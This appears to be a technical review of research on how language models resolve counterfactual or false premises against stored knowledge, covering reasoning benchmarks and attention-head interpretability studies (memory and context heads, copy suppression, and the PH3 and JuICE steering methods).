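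Even in mathematics, it can be unclear which other facts a false premise changes. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Better Think Thrice*: "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" A prime is divisible only by 1 and itself, so the answer should be no. But if the premise leaves multiplication unchanged, 6 is still 2 times 3, and the answer is yes.

Lin and colleagues propose a test that does not need a correct answer to the counterfactual question. The model answers an ordinary question, then a version with a changed premise, and then a third version that reverses the change. The first and last answers should match. Most of the small open models they tested were less consistent than accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the models were generally more consistent than accurate on questions about short computer programs. The method avoids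 disputed answers by not marking the middle one, so a model that ignored both changes would give the same answer three times and pass. Lin and colleagues note a similar risk if developers train models on this measure, because the model can see its first answer when it writes the last.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, accept that many such questions have several good answers, and score the explanation instead. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions like "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" GPT-5.4, as the judge, breaks each response into causal claims and measures the share of links between them that the response supports. Separately, it scores the response against criteria for that question, including faithfulness to the premise. The final score is the average of the two.

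GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models on WhatIfBench, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The same six models scored 90% to 93% on IfQA, a set of questions with counterfactual premises and short reference answers, and 77% to 86% on CounterBench, where the causal structure is given in the questions. So by 2026, leading models could usually answer narrow questions with counterfactual premises correctly. The WhatIfBench scores are not percentages of questions answered correctly, and a strict marking scheme would lower them even for good answers.

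Among responses scoring below 60, the judge found that 14.5% of GPT-5.5's drifted from the premise back to the real world, compared with 30.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 36% to 39% for the other four models. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common in every model, at 49% to 70%. These models therefore had more trouble working out the consequences of the premise in enough detail than keeping to it.

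### Belief bias and the form of the argument

Logic puzzles avoid the dispute over how much else a false premise changes, because the answer has to follow from the stated premises alone. Although this means they do not test whether a model can combine a false premise with stored knowledge, they do test whether stored knowledge interferes with its reasoning. People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, whatever the logic. Psychologists call this belief bias.

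Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested whether stored knowledge affects how 11 models judge arguments. They used five existing sets of problems and a new one, CounterLogic, which they built from real categories such as siameses, cats and felines. They told the models to reason step by step and to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. On valid arguments, average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when it did not.

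The gap depended heavily on the argument's form but hardly at all on its length. It was minimal for modus ponens but more than 30 percentage points for disjunctive syllogism ("A or B; not A; therefore B"). PrOntoQA uses only modus ponens, which may be why false ontologies did so little harm there. Joishy and colleagues also replaced the category names in another set of syllogisms with random strings. Accuracy was highest for believable arguments, lower for the random strings and lowest for unbelievable arguments, so false content did hurt compared with meaningless content on these problems.

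### Whether written reasoning helps

In the same experiment, models were more accurate when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, but the order of the three conditions did not change. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure on syllogisms. Models instructed to reason step by step and to "ignore the meaning, realism, or plausibility of the statements" still often wrote plausible-looking arguments that ended with the believable verdict. Written reasoning gives a model more chances both to apply the premise and to bring in the stored fact.

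Models trained to reason at length do better, at least on syllogisms. The table shows results from Joishy and colleagues for two ordinary models and two reasoning models from early 2025. Each cell shows accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions, followed by accuracy on those with unbelievable conclusions.

| Model | Syllogisms | CounterLogic | FOLIO | LogicBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
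| Qwen-2.5 72B | 96.5 / 49.3 | 83.5 / 77.3 | 93.0 / 83.8 | 86.4 / 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 / 76.1 | 64.8 / 58.6 | 88.1 / 68.1 | 86.4 / 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B (reasoning) | 98.6 / 97.6 | 86.6 / 82.7 | 94.6 / 79.3 | 85.9 / 77.2 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 89.7 / 89.7 | 83.3 / 81.2 | 90.9 / 76.1 | 84.3 / 69.0 |

The bias almost disappears in the reasoning models on syllogisms and is small on CounterLogic. It seems to return on FOLIO, which has longer arguments in story form, and on LogicBench, but the comparison is weaker for those two sets. They have no believability labels, so Joishy and colleagues had language models judge whether each conclusion was true. The resulting believable and unbelievable groups contain different problems, and one group may be harder. The better-controlled results on syllogisms and CounterLogic suggest that extended reasoning removes most of the interference.

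*DERELAB* (2026) supports the same conclusion, using rules that allow exceptions. It tests whether models revise a belief when new evidence goes against it. Of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, 17 showed a statistically significant bias towards the original belief. In Qwen3-32B with extended thinking, the bias was negligible for one of the two reasoning types.

These results seem to conflict with GPT-5's near-chance performance on the causal questions. One possible explanation is that syllogisms only require a model to set its knowledge aside, while the causal questions also require it to decide which knowledge to keep. The other is that some of the causal questions have no agreed answer, so more reasoning can't help. The strong IfQA scores in 2026 somewhat favour the second explanation, but nobody has rerun the causal questions without the disputed items.

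A better reasoning prompt helps only modestly on open questions. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a prompt designed for step-by-step causal reasoning, its WhatIfBench score rose by 2.6 points. Nearly all of the gain came from answers meeting more of the marking criteria, and the share of supported causal links barely changed.

Joishy and colleagues had more success by first asking the model whether the conclusion was factually true, and only then giving it the argument to judge. This cut the average gap between believable and unbelievable arguments from 14 points to 7, and raised GPT-4o's accuracy on syllogisms from 86.8% to 99.7%. It did not help every model on every test, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same syllogisms fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. Putting both requests in a single prompt gave no improvement. Joishy and colleagues think the separate question leads the model to keep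 its knowledge apart from the rules of the task. A simpler possibility is that the model no longer confuses truth with validity once it has answered whether the conclusion is true.

Worked examples in the prompt can also change how much a model relies on its training. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models solved problems containing deliberate errors, such as additions swapped for subtractions. Four or five faulty examples made little difference, but with 40, accuracy on school mathematics and date questions fell by about half. Confusion alone could explain that drop. On a yes-or-no puzzle about coin flips, however, examples with reversed answers led the models to reverse their own answers systematically, which suggests they were following the examples. A single false premise contradicts stored knowledge without the support of repeated examples.

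Some developers leave the judgement to a program that has no stored knowledge. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a shared competition on syllogisms, marked systems down for being swayed by believability. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the score was

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})},$$

where CE, the content effect, measures how far believability influences the system's verdicts. With no such influence, the score equals the accuracy. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model translates the sentences into formal logic and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. The prover treats "all mammals are cats" like any other formula, although an error in the translation could still lead it to the wrong verdict.

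## Attribution and ablation: attention heads that favour context or memory

When a model answers "London" to the Poland prompt, its output does not show whether copying was strong or recall was weak. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 examined individual attention heads to find the explanation, combining attribution with interventions such as ablation.

### How a head gets credit for an answer

Attribution is possible because the heads' outputs add up. The usual description of a transformer joins the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to letting each head work independently and add its own vector to the residual stream. The calculation for one head at the last token has four steps:

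1. The head gives each token $j$ that it can read an attention weight $a_j$.
2. It computes a value vector $v_j$ at each of those tokens and converts it with an output matrix $W_O$. The head's output is the weighted sum $o_h = \sum_j a_j W_O v_j$.
3. The dot product of $o_h$ with the unembedding vector for "London" is the amount the head adds to that word's logit. The dot product with the vector for "Warsaw" gives the amount it adds to the other.
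4. The first amount minus the second is $\Delta_h$, the head's push towards the stated answer.

The attention weights from step 1 would not be enough by themselves. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with two heads. One puts 30% of its attention on the relevant phrase but adds almost nothing to the answer's logit, while the other puts 8% there and adds 1.3. Since a head's output is a sum over tokens, a researcher can split its contribution to the logit by token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this to measure how much of the next word's logit comes from each of two parts of a prompt.

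Suppose, for example, that the vectors have only three numbers each, with $u_{\text{London}} = (2, 0, 1)$ and $u_{\text{Warsaw}} = (0, 2, 1)$. Their difference is $(2, -2, 0)$, so anything a head writes in the third place changes both cities' scores equally and doesn't affect the choice.

| Part of the model (invented) | Vector it adds | Adds to "London" | Adds to "Warsaw" | Push towards "London" |
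|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1.0, 0.2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.9 | +1.6 |
| Head B | (0.1, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| Head C | (−0.5, 0.0, 0.2) | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Everything else | (0.9, 0.3, 1.0) | 2.8 | 1.6 | +1.2 |
| Total | (1.5, 1.3, 2.0) | 5.0 | 4.6 | +0.4 |

"London" scores 0.4 higher than "Warsaw", which makes it about 1.5 times as probable. Without head A, the difference would be −1.2 and the model would answer "Warsaw".

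Heads B and C both favour the stored answer, B by raising "Warsaw" and C mainly by lowering "London". If a researcher doubled head C's output, the total would become −0.6 and the model would answer "Warsaw", even though the logit for "Warsaw" would rise only from 4.6 to 4.8. A negative push therefore does not show that a head retrieves stored knowledge.

### Where attribution and ablation disagree

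Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found across several model families that removing a head often changes the result by less than the head's credited amount in the sum. For example, removing a head credited with 0.5 might lower the right word's logit by only 0.2, because the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3. The amount of this self-repair varies greatly between prompts.

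Some of the self-repair comes from a step the example left out. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final vector by a measure of its size, and attribution treats that divisor as fixed. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, which shrinks the divisor and so enlarges the contributions of the remaining components. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of the effect.

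Attribution can also give a head too much credit. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) showed in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* that some components erase the output of earlier ones. If a later layer erased head A's output, the table would still credit A with +1.6, and the cancelling −1.6 would be counted under "everything else".

Direct attribution underestimates the importance of a head that acts through later heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared direct and total effects for the 45 components with the largest direct effects in DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The two measures agreed only loosely. The top two components had much smaller total effects than their direct effects suggested, and one head had a large total effect that came mostly through other heads. Attribution is therefore useful for finding candidate heads, but measuring how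 much the answer depends on them requires an intervention.

### Scaling a single head on the capitals prompts

Yu and colleagues combined the two methods in 2023. After testing GPT-2 and Pythia models on the capitals prompts, they examined the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B more closely. They used attribution to identify some heads that promoted the stored capital and others that promoted the stated one. They then multiplied a head's value vectors by a constant while the model ran. Because a head's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, this scales the whole output by the same constant. A constant of zero removes the head's contribution, and a constant above one strengthens it.

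*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined this work, reports that the method worked much better in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, weakening a single head that favoured the stored capital substantially lowered the share of stored answers relative to stated ones. Strengthening such heads never raised the share of stored answers above 20%, so "Warsaw" did not become the usual answer.

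Yu and colleagues also examined what the heads write. They took the matrix that turns a head's input into its output, split it into its main directions, and decoded each direction into words. The words were closely related to geography for all the heads they had identified except the one contributing most to the stated answer, whose words had no particular subject. This would fit if the geography heads helped to recall capitals and the other head copied whatever it attended to. The evidence is only suggestive, because a head can write geographical words without recalling a fact. The head they had identified also generalised poorly to questions on a wider range of topics.

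The scaling experiment shows that particular heads influence the choice between two capitals in one model, but not what information those heads use or whether they would have any effect on a question about the Eiffel Tower.

### Following both answers through GPT-2

Ortu and colleagues studied where in the model the stated and stored answers appear, and which components determine the one it favours. They used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Their main model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and they used Pythia-6.9B as a check. GPT-2 small favoured the stated answer on 96% of the prompts.

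They first applied the logit lens at every token and layer. In the early layers, "Apple" had its highest logit at the subject, "iPhone", and the first MLP layer roughly doubled it, from 0.38 to 0.74 in the first sentence and from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second. "Google" was strongest at its own position in the prompt, as expected, because the vector there starts out as the vector for "Google". At the last token, both logits rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 in the final one, and "Google" began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. Recall therefore seemed to continue even when the model output "Google". The raw logits are weak evidence of this, however, because they can rise for all words at once without making any of them more probable.

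Next, they attributed the difference between the two answers to each layer's attention and MLP parts. The first five layers contributed almost nothing. In later layers, both parts mostly favoured "Google", and attention nearly always had the larger effect. The last attention layer instead favoured "Apple" by about 0.8.

A few heads accounted for most of the attention effect. Researchers label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favoured the stated answer. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the stored answer, and together supplied about 70% of the network's total push towards it.

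L10H7 and L11H10 attended mainly to "Google", as the copying heads did, rather than to "iPhone", where they might have read "Apple" from the vector. They lowered the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads in the model, and added less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers did. They therefore helped the stored answer mainly by suppressing the stated one, as head C did in the example.

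This agreed with an earlier account of L10H7. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had found that on ordinary text the head mainly stops the model from repeating itself. For example, earlier layers may predict another "love" after "All's fair in love and". L10H7 detects that prediction, attends back to the "love" in the prompt and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. Researchers later disputed whether such heads treat false statements differently from other copied text.

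### Reweighting two numbers

Ortu and colleagues also tested the two heads by intervention. Removing both lowered the share of stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. They then strengthened the heads by multiplying a single attention weight in each, the one from the last token to "Google", and left the other weights unchanged. Multiplying it by five made the heads attend more to the false answer, but the model gave that answer less often, and the share of stored answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

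Yu and colleagues had failed to get a comparable rise in Pythia-1.4B. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their own wider range of topics, different prompt wording or more precise intervention might explain the difference. The last explanation is plausible because scaling a head's whole output also amplifies information from the rest of the prompt, whereas Ortu and colleagues amplified only the information from the false answer.

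The 50% figure does not measure recall, though. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that each model could complete correctly without the false sentence. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5,179 of GPT-2's 10,000 prompts met that condition, compared with 9,137 of Pythia's. The paper still reproduced the main findings about heads after removing the prompts that did not meet it.

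Many of the remaining prompts also contain the correct answer in the subject's name, as in questions about who makes the Nintendo DS Lite. Campregher and colleagues found this in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. Once the model stops copying "Google" on such a prompt, it can get the right answer by copying "Nintendo" from the product's name. This overlap may also explain why the stored answer showed up so clearly at the subject in the early layers, since Dotsinski and colleagues did not see it there on topics where the name contains no clue.

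Ortu and colleagues also sorted the prompts by the similarity of the true and false words and found that models gave the stored answer more often when the words were alike. In the most similar tenth of prompts, Pythia-6.9B gave it almost 45% of the time. The researchers describe this as confusion between similar words. A possible reason, which they did not test, follows from the attribution formula. If "Apple" and "Google" have similar unembedding vectors, a head that copies "Google" also raises the logit of "Apple", so it changes the difference between their logits only slightly.

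### Dividing heads into memory heads and context heads

The third study, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), examined two larger models, GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and GPT-J. It introduced the labels that later work uses. Its prompts took forms like "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:", and it included only countries whose capitals the model had stored.

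Switching off groups of neighbouring early MLP layers had a large effect on the answer, as did switching off groups of middle and late attention layers at the last token. The next experiment stopped the last token from attending to particular words. In the early and middle layers, the relation in the question ("capital of") mattered first, followed by the country in the question.

In the middle and late layers, the words of the false sentence also affected the answer. When GPT-2 XL was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, and blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made it less probable. The last token therefore drew the stored answer partly from the false sentence. This is possible because "France" comes before "Rome", so the vector at "France" contains no information about the false claim.

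A variation on this experiment placed a true sentence about the capital before the false one. GPT-2 XL then gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the capital from the true sentence instead of drawing on the country to find it. A model that answers "Paris" may therefore be using copying heads for that answer too.

Jin and colleagues then scored every head by how sensitive each answer was to the head's output, and found heads with opposite effects in the middle and late layers. They called the top 5% for the stored answer "memory heads" and the top 5% for the stated answer "context heads". They also decoded each head's output and recorded how often the top word was one of the two answers. The memory heads produced the stored answer far more often than the stated one, and the context heads did the reverse. At least some memory heads in GPT-2 XL therefore seem to add the stored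 answer directly, like head B in the example. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the two main heads on the stored side added little in favour of the stored answer.

### Path patching and PH3

The sensitivity score has a weakness, which is that other heads affect it. Jin and colleagues therefore switched to path patching, a more selective form of activation patching that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. To score a head for its role in following the context, they did the following:

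1. They ran the model on the original prompt and recorded the output of every head.
2. They ran it on a corrupted prompt, in which an "unknown" token replaced "Rome", and recorded the outputs again.
3. They ran the original prompt once more with every head fixed at its original output, except for the head under test, which got its output from the corrupted run.

The score is the average change in the gap between the two answers. If $P$ gives the probabilities in the original run and $P'$ those after the swap,

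$$S_{\text{context}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})) - (P'(\text{Rome}) - P'(\text{Paris}))\big].$$

A positive score means the head helped "Rome" by reading it from the prompt, and a negative score means it worked against "Rome". The memory score was computed by replacing both mentions of France instead and reversing the order of the answers. All the other heads stay fixed, so they cannot compensate for the change, and the score misses any influence the tested head has through them.

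Their method, PH3 (pruning heads via path patching), controls the model by setting the heads with the most negative scores to zero. It removes the heads that count most against the stated answer to make the model follow the context, or those that count most against the stored answer to make it rely on memory. They used 200 development examples to choose what share of heads to remove, between 1% and 15%, and 5% usually worked well, which is 60 heads in GPT-2 XL. A head like L10H7 would presumably get a negative context score, since it lowers the stated answer only when that answer is in the prompt, so PH3 would remove it to make the model follow the context.

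On the capitals prompts, PH3 raised the average rate of stored answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. When used to favour stated answers instead, it raised their rate from 50.3% to 88.8%. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and two each from the OPT, Pythia and LLaMA2 families, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

These averages come from the same kind of question that Jin and colleagues used to choose the heads. They also tested the models on other questions with the same heads removed, and the table shows those results averaged over the eight models.

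| Question | Stored answers, before and after PH3 towards memory | Stated answers, before and after PH3 towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 50% → 94% | 50% → 89% |
| Official language | 27% → 71% | 73% → 87% |
| Country of a city | 37% → 55% | 62% → 88% |
| Continent of a country | 28% → 55% | 72% → 79% |

The effect held for every relation, though the gain towards memory was much smaller for countries and continents than for capitals. The method also failed in some cases, which the averages do not show. In OPT-1.3B, removing heads to favour the context on continent questions lowered the rate of stated answers from 81% to 44%. Only 2% of answers were stored ones, so more than half were neither stated nor stored. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they removed may have other functions, and they did not test whether the models lost other abilities.

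The gain towards memory still answers part of the question that behavioural tests left open. Removing heads cannot give a model a fact it lacks. LLaMA2-7B gave the stored capital 46% of the time before pruning and 98% afterwards, so the stored answer must have been recoverable on most of the prompts where the model had answered from the context. On those prompts, the model gave the context's answer because of what some heads added, not because recall had failed.

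Instructions were much less reliable in these models. Prompting LLaMA2-13B to use its memory and ignore the context lowered the rate of stored answers from 61% to 0.4%. When Jin and colleagues chose the heads to remove by the earlier sensitivity score instead of path patching, the rate of stored answers in GPT-2 XL rose to only 72% instead of 98%. Later studies compared PH3 with methods that steer a model without removing heads.

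Jin and colleagues also tested PH3 on ordinary questions from Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages in each prompt, at least one of them relevant. Across three models, removing 3% of heads to favour the context raised the share of correct answers recovered by about 5 percentage points, or 6.2 when combined with an instruction to use the passages. These gains were much smaller than on the capitals prompts.

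### Context heads as copying heads

All three studies used repetition tests, so a head that copies any prominent word would count as a context head. There is good evidence that this happened in GPT-2 small.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues had studied the same model on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The model's stored knowledge doesn't determine who received the drink. Using path patching, they found three main heads that promote "Mary" (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) and two that suppress it (L10H7 and L11H10). To test whether the first three copy names in general, they fed each head the vector of a single name and decoded its output. The same name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

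Those three heads are among the four that Ortu and colleagues found to favour the false answer most strongly, and the two opposing heads are the same two that favoured the fact. So the heads that appear to settle a conflict between context and memory do much the same thing in a sentence without one. GPT-2 small also has spare copying heads, which took over when Wang and colleagues removed the first three heads at once, and the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%.

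The evidence about larger models is less direct. Jin and colleagues took the transfer from capitals to languages and continents as a sign that their memory and context heads were universal. But general copying would transfer just as well, because the prompt always contains the stated answer. The wider claim that a head has a fixed role is also doubtful, since Dotsinski and colleagues found that the heads that matter vary with the model, the prompt and the topic.

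Answering a question that requires inference takes more than copying, and may depend on other heads. Gema and colleagues tested six recent models, including Qwen3-8B, on long texts where the question shares no words with the relevant sentence. For example, a model might have to answer "Yuki" from a sentence that links Yuki to the Eiffel Tower. They ranked heads by how much each contributed to the answer when attending to that sentence, and compared this with a standard ranking that scores heads on literal copying.

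Disabling the top 50 heads from the new ranking reduced Qwen3-8B's score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the top 50 from the copying ranking reduced it to 0.292. Simple recall, such as naming the country that Paris is in, still worked with the new ranking's top 50 heads disabled. A search for context heads with the Poland prompt could therefore miss many of the heads that a model uses to work with the meaning of a premise. However, the texts in this test did not contradict the models' stored knowledge, so it is unclear whether the same heads would help a model place the Eiffel Tower in Italy.

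## Repeat studies: whether heads keep their roles

Calling a component a context head or a memory head implies that it plays the same role on other prompts. In 2025, two groups at the University of Amsterdam tested this by repeating the experiments of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, then varying the wording, the topic and, in one case, the model. The main results held on the original kind of prompt, but they depended heavily on using that kind.

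### Other models, wordings and topics

Dotsinski and colleagues found the same overall pattern in both models, with a few heads in the later layers having most of the influence. In Pythia, however, the stored answer was stronger at the words for the relation ("was developed by") than at the subject ("iPhone"), which contradicts the claim that it is strongest at the subject.

The pattern was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Attribution identified only one head that strongly favoured the stated answer, while many heads contributed to the stored answer. Disabling the one strong head, or strengthening the two main heads that favoured the stored answer, raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%. The choice may depend on more heads in Llama, or attribution may have identified the wrong ones.

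Dotsinski and colleagues also changed the prompts for GPT-2 small. They replaced the opening word "Redefine", and separately turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). They ran each version on the unmodified model, then with the original study's edit, which multiplies the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the stated answer by five. The table shows how often the model gave the stored answer, counting only prompts where it gave either the stored or the stated answer.

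| Prompt | Unmodified | Two heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5% | 46% |
| "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| "Fact Check" | 3% | 32% |
| "Validate" | 6% | 50% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 50% | 94% |

Phrasing the prompt as a question increased the stored answer's share as much as editing the heads did. Part of the effect of phrasing may come from the choice of facts, since the question set included only facts that GPT-2 could also recall in question form. The 94% also overstates the edit's effect because it leaves out about 1,400 of the 4,329 questions, on which the edited model gave some other answer. Across all questions, the stored answer's share rose only from 50% to 64%.

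Campregher and colleagues got a similar result from a smaller change. They rewrote the false sentence in the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and kept the ending "iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small then gave the stored answer on 22% of prompts instead of 4%, with no change to its heads. When both sentences had the new form, the rate fell below 1%. So word-for-word repetition, which all the original prompts contained, makes copying unusually strong.

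The effect of strengthening the two heads also depended on topic. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject, strengthening the heads made stored answers outnumber stated ones in only three categories: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecom. On other topics, the model still mostly gave the stated answer. The first two categories supplied over half of the prompts, including many where the product's name reveals the answer.

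Campregher and colleagues found that the type of answer affected each head's contribution far more than the type of subject did. In GPT-2 small, the main heads varied in strength, but each continued to favour the same kind of answer, stated or stored. Some heads in Pythia-6.9B switched between the two. For example, L24H5 favoured the stated answer when the answer was a place and the stored answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it despite its large effect on individual prompts.

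### Suppressing any copied word

These studies also addressed a disagreement about L10H7 and L11H10. Ortu and colleagues had said that both heads promote the fact by suppressing the false answer. McDougall and colleagues had argued that L10H7 suppresses copied words in general, an explanation that doesn't depend on whether the words are false.

McDougall and colleagues based this partly on the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. The weights also make L10H7 attend most strongly to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict, which held for 96% of the vocabulary in a simplified calculation. They then stripped the head of everything except this behaviour and ran the model on ordinary web text. The stripped head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions.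 In the iPhone prompt, the model is about to copy "Google", so suppressing that word happens to help "Apple".

Campregher and colleagues tested the two accounts by making the first sentence true: "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". A head that suppresses only false answers should have little effect here, while one that suppresses any copied word should make "Apple" less likely. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to "Apple" by five, GPT-2 small answered correctly less than 90% of the time, and with a factor of ten, less than 70%. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70% at a factor of ten, mostly because it wrote "the" or "also" instead.

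Scaling a head by a factor of ten takes it far outside its normal range and might disrupt the model's answer to any prompt. But Campregher and colleagues made the same change to random heads in the same layers of GPT-2, and the model mostly kept giving the stated answer on prompts with a false statement. The evidence therefore favours general copy suppression.

General suppression would also explain what the model outputs once it stops copying. On prompts where the subject's name contained the answer, GPT-2 small with the strengthened heads gave the stored answer 71% of the time. On the rest, it gave the stored answer only 23% of the time, and 45% of the time it gave neither the stored answer nor the copied one. Suppressing "Google" makes other answers more likely, but another part of the model has to supply "Apple". Pythia-6.9B did a little better on prompts where the name didn't contain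 the answer, with the same kind of change raising stored answers from about 30% to about 40%.

### When a false sentence becomes a passage

The Amsterdam groups worked with single false sentences. Li and colleagues, who built the ParaConflict dataset, asked whether a component has the same effect when the false claim comes in a fluent passage. They tested Gemma-2b, a small Google model, on questions about capitals that it could answer without a false claim in the prompt.

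The researchers first removed whole attention and MLP parts, one layer at a time, and measured the probability of the stored answer. When nothing in the prompt conflicted with that answer, removing almost any part lowered its probability. After a single false sentence, some removals lowered it and others raised it. After a false passage, almost every removal raised it. Of the model's 26 layers, only six had an attention part whose removal raised the probability in all three cases, and only one had such an MLP part.

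Next, they removed heads one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal raised the probability of the stated answer after a single false sentence. The table gives the changes in probability for the top four.

| Head removed | Single sentence: stated answer | Single sentence: stored answer | Passage: stated answer | Passage: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
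| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these "context heads" because removing them makes the model follow the context more. In Jin and colleagues' terms, they would be memory heads, since they favour the stored answer when the model is given a single sentence. L9H3 and L13H5 have the opposite effect when the model is given a passage, where removing them makes it less likely to give the stated answer.

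Fouilhé and colleagues take this to mean that editing a single head may not steer a model reliably. That seems right, but the result does not show that the two heads write different information in the two cases. Removing a head also changes the input to every later component, so the reversal could come from those components. The passages also differ from the single sentences in repetition and question wording. The table covers only four heads in one small model.

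### Why good edits can cancel out

Jin and colleagues had controlled models by removing many heads at once. Li and colleagues tested whether the gains from removing individual heads add up. Using a small set of questions about capitals, each paired with a false passage, they ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the stored answer. They then removed the heads with the largest effects together and tested the model on the remaining questions.

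| Heads removed | Probability of the stored answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing any single head in the ranking helped, but removing ten together worked less well than removing three. This is probably because each head was tested in an otherwise intact model. Once the earlier heads are gone, the later ones receive different input and may behave differently.

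Copy suppression is an example of this in GPT-2 small. If a researcher removes the copying heads, L10H7 has less to suppress, which partly offsets the removal. In the test with Mary and John, McDougall and colleagues estimated that the two suppressing heads account for 39% of the model's self-repair after the main copying heads are removed. Nobody has shown that this happens in Gemma.

### Running the model twice

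Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE (Just Run Twice) to avoid this interference. To push a model towards its stored answers, it works as follows:

1. Take four example questions, each with no conflict, with a false sentence and with a false passage.
2. Scale each head's output up or down, one head at a time, and record the change in the probability of the stored answer.
3. Discard any head whose scaling lowers that probability in any of the three conditions. From the rest, keep the 5 or 10 best heads to strengthen and the 5 or 10 best to weaken, depending on the model's size.
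4. For a new prompt, run the model normally and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
5. Run it again on the same prompt, and add a multiple of each saved output to what that head produces this time.

If $h_1$ is a head's output in the first run and $h_2$ its output in the second, the edited output is

$$h_2 + \beta h_1,$$

where $\beta$ is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. For comparison, Li and colleagues also tested a version called JuNE (Just Run Once), which scales the heads during a single run and so produces $h_2 + \beta h_2$.

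The difference matters when an earlier edit has changed a head's behaviour. In an invented example, a head normally adds 2 to the stated answer's lead, so the method selects it for removal with $\beta = -1$. In the edited run, weaker copying earlier in the model causes this head to push towards the stored answer by 1 instead. The one-run version sets the head's output to zero, which removes this new push. JuICE keeps it and also subtracts the original push of 2 towards the stated answer, for a total of 3 towards the stored answer. The edits can still change the outputs of later heads, but those changes no longer affect the size or direction of each correction.

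The next table shows how often six models gave the true answer, averaged over the six relations in ParaConflict. Each cell gives the percentage after a false sentence, then after a false passage. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only capital cities.

| Model | Unmodified | Told to use memory | PH3 | One run (JuNE) | Two runs (JuICE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 11.3 / 0.2 | 29.6 / 10.5 | 41.1 / 42.4 | 59.4 / 52.7 | 75.3 / 73.4 |
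| Llama-2 7B | 25.9 / 0.2 | 55.0 / 19.8 | 82.0 / 54.5 | 74.4 / 71.1 | 82.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 11.0 / 0.4 | 70.1 / 3.7 | 78.1 / 39.2 | 77.4 / 73.7 | 84.2 / 84.7 |
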